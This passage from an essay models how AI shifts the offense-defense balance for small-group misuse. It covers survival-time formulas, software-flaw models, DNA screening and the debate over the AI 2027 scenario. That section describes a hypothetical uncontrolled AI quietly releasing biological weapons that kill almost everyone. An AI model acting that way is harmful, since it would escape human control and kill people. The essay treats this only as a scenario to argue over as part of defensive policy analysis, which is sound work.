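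*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a similar model, in which E people have the means to end civilisation and each uses them in a given year with probability P. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 such people and a P of one in 10 million, the median is 700 years, but the chance that civilisation ends reaches 1% in about ten years. With a million such people, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low. To gauge how large E could become, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though far fewer could engineer an organism.

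Halving E × P doubles the median survival time, which helps if people use the extra years to build better protection. But these figures assume E, the number of capable people, stays constant. If AI doubled that number every year, starting from 10,000, the ten-year risk would be 64% instead of 1%.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Attempts often succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose a thousand attackers all follow one recipe, which has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the defenders and succeeding, and otherwise none can work. The average chance per attempt is 1 in 1,000. If the attempts were independent, that average would give a 63% chance of at least one success, but with a shared recipe the chance is about 10%. If the recipe is sound, though, about ten attempts succeed. A shared weakness in the defence has the same effect. Expected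 fraud losses are the same whether or not attempts are independent, because they depend only on the average.

Differences between attackers can raise the risk. Suppose ten of the thousand are experts who would succeed half the time, and the other 990 are amateurs who would succeed 0.5% of the time. Defenders stop half of the experts and about 90% of the amateurs. The averages are almost exactly those in the table's 63% row, but the chance of at least one success is over 96%. Sotos gives the extreme case, in which somebody acquires the means in order to use them and survival time drops to zero. An assessor therefore needs to know how many *capable* attackers the defence stops, and looking for openly stated intent mostly finds less capable ones.

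Better awareness can also change N and s. If a town notices a troubled teenager early and helps, there may be no attempt. If employees know what a fake call from the IT department sounds like, fewer of these calls work. But publicity can raise N by giving people ideas, as al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons showed.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

AI gives attackers and defenders more capacity at the same time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides' investments grow together. In their model of software flaws, a program has V flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. This leaves the attacker with A × (1 − D/V) usable flaws.

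Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and each side searches for them independently. If each finds 100, the attacker will have, on average, 90 that the defender missed. That number rises to 250 if each finds 500, then falls to 90 if each finds 900 and to zero once both have found them all. More investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. The turning point comes sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they then tend to find the same flaws.

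In the model, defenders fix every flaw they find, which is far from true at present. Anthropic's own figures show a fix rate of roughly 12% for flaws reported to maintainers. At that rate, if defenders find 900 flaws and an attacker also finds 900, the attacker can still use about 800. AI that finds flaws faster could leave defenders worse off for years, unless repairs speed up too.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the result to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and points out that they benefit only if they invest. It also notes that attackers don't have the capacity to exploit every vulnerability. That limit has presumably protected many schools and small firms, and cheap AI labour could remove it.

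Defenders win in the end only if they can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably fails this condition. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, 9% of the missiles get through however many are fired, so doubling both sides' arsenals doubles the damage.

The paper leaves pathogens and social engineering to later work, but the same reasoning gives some idea of what to expect. Correcting new rumours one at a time resembles missile defence, since each needs its own investigation. Automatically matching copies of an image that already has a note is closer to full coverage, because one correction deals with every copy. Designing a separate vaccine for each new virus also resembles missile defence, while an air filter works against many viruses at once.

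Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies what happens when one defender has to protect several places, such as email, cloud accounts and employees' phones. The model compares how much a little more AI helps each side at the start of the race:

R = αK^ρ / (δS(1 + γ(K − 1)))

- R is the attacker's benefit divided by the defender's, so a value below 1 favours the defender.
- α is how much AI helps the attacker, and δ is how effective the defender's AI is.
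- K is the number of places to protect, and S is the defender's capacity to process warning signs. (Bono writes N and s, which have other meanings above.)
- ρ is how thinly that capacity spreads as K grows, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.
- γ is how much a warning sign in one place helps detection in the others, from 0 to 1.

Suppose α/(δS) is 0.5, ρ is 1 and there are ten places. If nobody connects the signs, R is 5 and the attacker has a large advantage. If γ is 0.5, R falls to about 0.9. If every sign helps everywhere, R falls to 0.5, because pooling information cancels the advantage the attacker gets from having ten places to try.

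This is a good theoretical argument for shared sensemaking, although Bono doesn't test it on data. The paper also argues that firms share too few warning signs, because sharing helps everyone but the firm that does it receives only a small part of the benefit. Firms also overspend on private protection, because one firm's stronger defences may send the attacker to a neighbour. Bono presents both points as economic arguments and doesn't derive them from the model.

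Attackers in the model also adapt. The more a defender invests in defences, the more an attacker gains from learning to evade them, so R rises. Pooling can push attackers towards simple operations that leave few connected traces. This pressure may make a thief give up, but attackers with a lot at stake will change their methods and carry on. A lone biologist in one laboratory may leave almost nothing to connect.

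### What an assessor should track

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. But someone still has to decide where to spend money, and knowing how the balance is changing is more useful for that than knowing which side is ahead at one moment.

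An assessor has to watch the parts of the defence rather than wait for catastrophes to count. Even twenty years without an engineered pandemic is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any constant annual risk up to about 14%.

| Measure | What to count | Worsening trend | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of attempts that defenders reach at all | Defenders find more of the familiar attacks but miss new kinds | Nobody can directly count the plots that went unnoticed |
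| Latency | Time to respond, compared with the time the harm takes | Attackers get faster and defenders don't | A good median can hide very slow responses |
| False alarms | Innocent people or harmless items flagged for each real threat | Reviewers have less and less time for each flag | A low count may mean that the threshold is too strict |
| Warnings acted on | Share of confirmed warnings that lead to a repair, correction or arrest by a deadline | The backlog grows faster than the number of completed cases | Staff can raise the share by doing the easy cases first |
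| Cost per attempt | What one try costs the attacker, and what stopping it costs the defender | The attacker's cost falls faster | Volunteers' time and harm to innocent people may not appear in the accounts |

Coverage is the hardest to measure, but two independent sources of warnings allow a rough estimate. Suppose tips expose 40 plots, chat scanning exposes 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Scanning found 12 of the 40 plots that tips exposed, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all plots, there are about 100 in total, of which the two sources together found 58. The estimate will be too low if careful attackers avoid both. Planted tests can help with this. For instance, a licensed team could try to order dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers object.

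In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate losses from cybercrime by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. As the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains, they first estimate each factor with little or no AI, then estimate how it would change as AI does better on particular benchmarks. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of their nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise, so an assessor who watches only one factor could miss it. If all four factors rose by 30%, losses would nearly triple.

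Murray and colleagues don't recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Human experts estimated AI uplift for only one scenario, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers also used language models to simulate the experts, and the models often predicted less uplift than the humans did. Even so, publishing the estimates lets critics say exactly which one they think is wrong.

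In the many-attempts model, the expected number of successes stays constant only if the share of attempts that gets through falls as fast as N × s rises. If attempts double every year and s stays the same, a defence that now lets 10% through must let through only 5% next year and about 0.3% in five years. If it improves more slowly than that, the expected number of successes will rise even though the defence is getting better.

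Software looked worrying by this standard in late 2026, because attackers were exploiting serious flaws much faster than defenders patched them. But attackers were using only a tiny fraction of known flaws. If that fraction rises while repair times stay the same, defenders should treat it as a serious warning.

### The dispute over pace

"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI that nobody controls releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mainly objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, cancer is curable by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put filters and sensors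 in buildings.

Buterin expects an attacker with exclusive access to an excellent software bug finder to do well for a while, but he expects developers to find the bugs before releasing their code once everyone has such tools, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. He adds that defences needn't be perfect, because a high chance of even partial failure could deter an attack by an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

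Buterin's essay is about a rogue AI, so its arguments need adjusting for small groups. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Small groups mostly use models that are months behind the best, which is encouraging. But the chance of only partly succeeding won't deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who may think even a smaller catastrophe is worth causing.

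Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack and that a slower arrival of powerful AI would leave more time to prepare. But Kokotajlo expects power to be too concentrated by then, and fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Kokotajlo also points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. This applies directly to small groups, since a defence such as air filters wouldn't protect people from a bomb.

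Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems fine when rolling out physical infrastructure takes years anyway. This is less comforting when the attackers are human, because they need one working laboratory while the defenders need to fit out millions of buildings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He was arguing that people rarely build defences before harm arrives, even when they could. The record on extremism fits this. Trials had shown by 2024 that chatbots could reduce conspiracy beliefs, but a service for people drawn to violence was still in testing in 2026.

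The forum post *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* is more optimistic. It argues that easier assassination needn't lead to more presidents being killed, because the Secret Service would respond by buying an armoured car. This works when the target is valuable and its defender can afford protection. A school with an unpatched print server doesn't have the Secret Service's budget, and no single organisation bears all the harm of a pandemic.

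Biology may also favour attackers however fast defenders move. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

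Buterin seems right that defensive technology advances along with attack. AI already finds huge numbers of software flaws for defenders, and it forecasts about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. The critics are more convincing about institutions, which have been slow to use the defences they already have. This slowness is probably the larger problem for small-group misuse, because an unused defence doesn't change d.

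### Comparing sensemaking with other defences

The terms of the model also show what each kind of defence contributes against an engineered pathogen.

| Defence | Terms it mainly changes | How | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sensemaking | d, and sometimes N and s | People report plots and prepare for likely attacks | Secrecy, and institutions that don't act |
| Restricted access to AI models | s, and N if people give up | Attackers get less help with the difficult steps | Equally capable models that anyone can download |
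| DNA synthesis screening | d | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders | Suppliers that don't screen, and attackers who can make the DNA themselves |
| Physical protection, such as air filters | s, and the damage from a success | A release infects fewer people and may die out | Cost, and years of installation |

Restricting access also buys time, but only for as long as the adaptation buffer lasts. Filters keep working after AI capabilities have spread.

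Several moderate defences together can reduce risk as much as one that is almost perfect. In the case with a thousand attempts, an s of 1% and sensemaking that stops 90% of them, the risk is 63%. If restricted access halves the number of attempts, screening stops 80% of the plots that sensemaking misses, and filters halve s, the risk falls to about 5%. Sensemaking alone would have to stop 99.5% of attempts to achieve that.

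But 90% is a very generous estimate for secret laboratories. If sensemaking stopped only 20% of plots, the same package would leave a risk of about 33%, compared with 39% if sensemaking stopped none. Even these figures are too optimistic if the experts who get past the screening are the ones who never tell anybody their plans.

Sensemaking contributes more than those six points if it gets the other defences built and used. Voters have to accept the cost of filters, and legislators have to understand why screening should be compulsory. Sotos points out that a society with a defence must still decide, correctly and in time, to activate it, and an attacker can target that decision. A small group that releases a virus could also spread the rumour that the vaccine is the real weapon.
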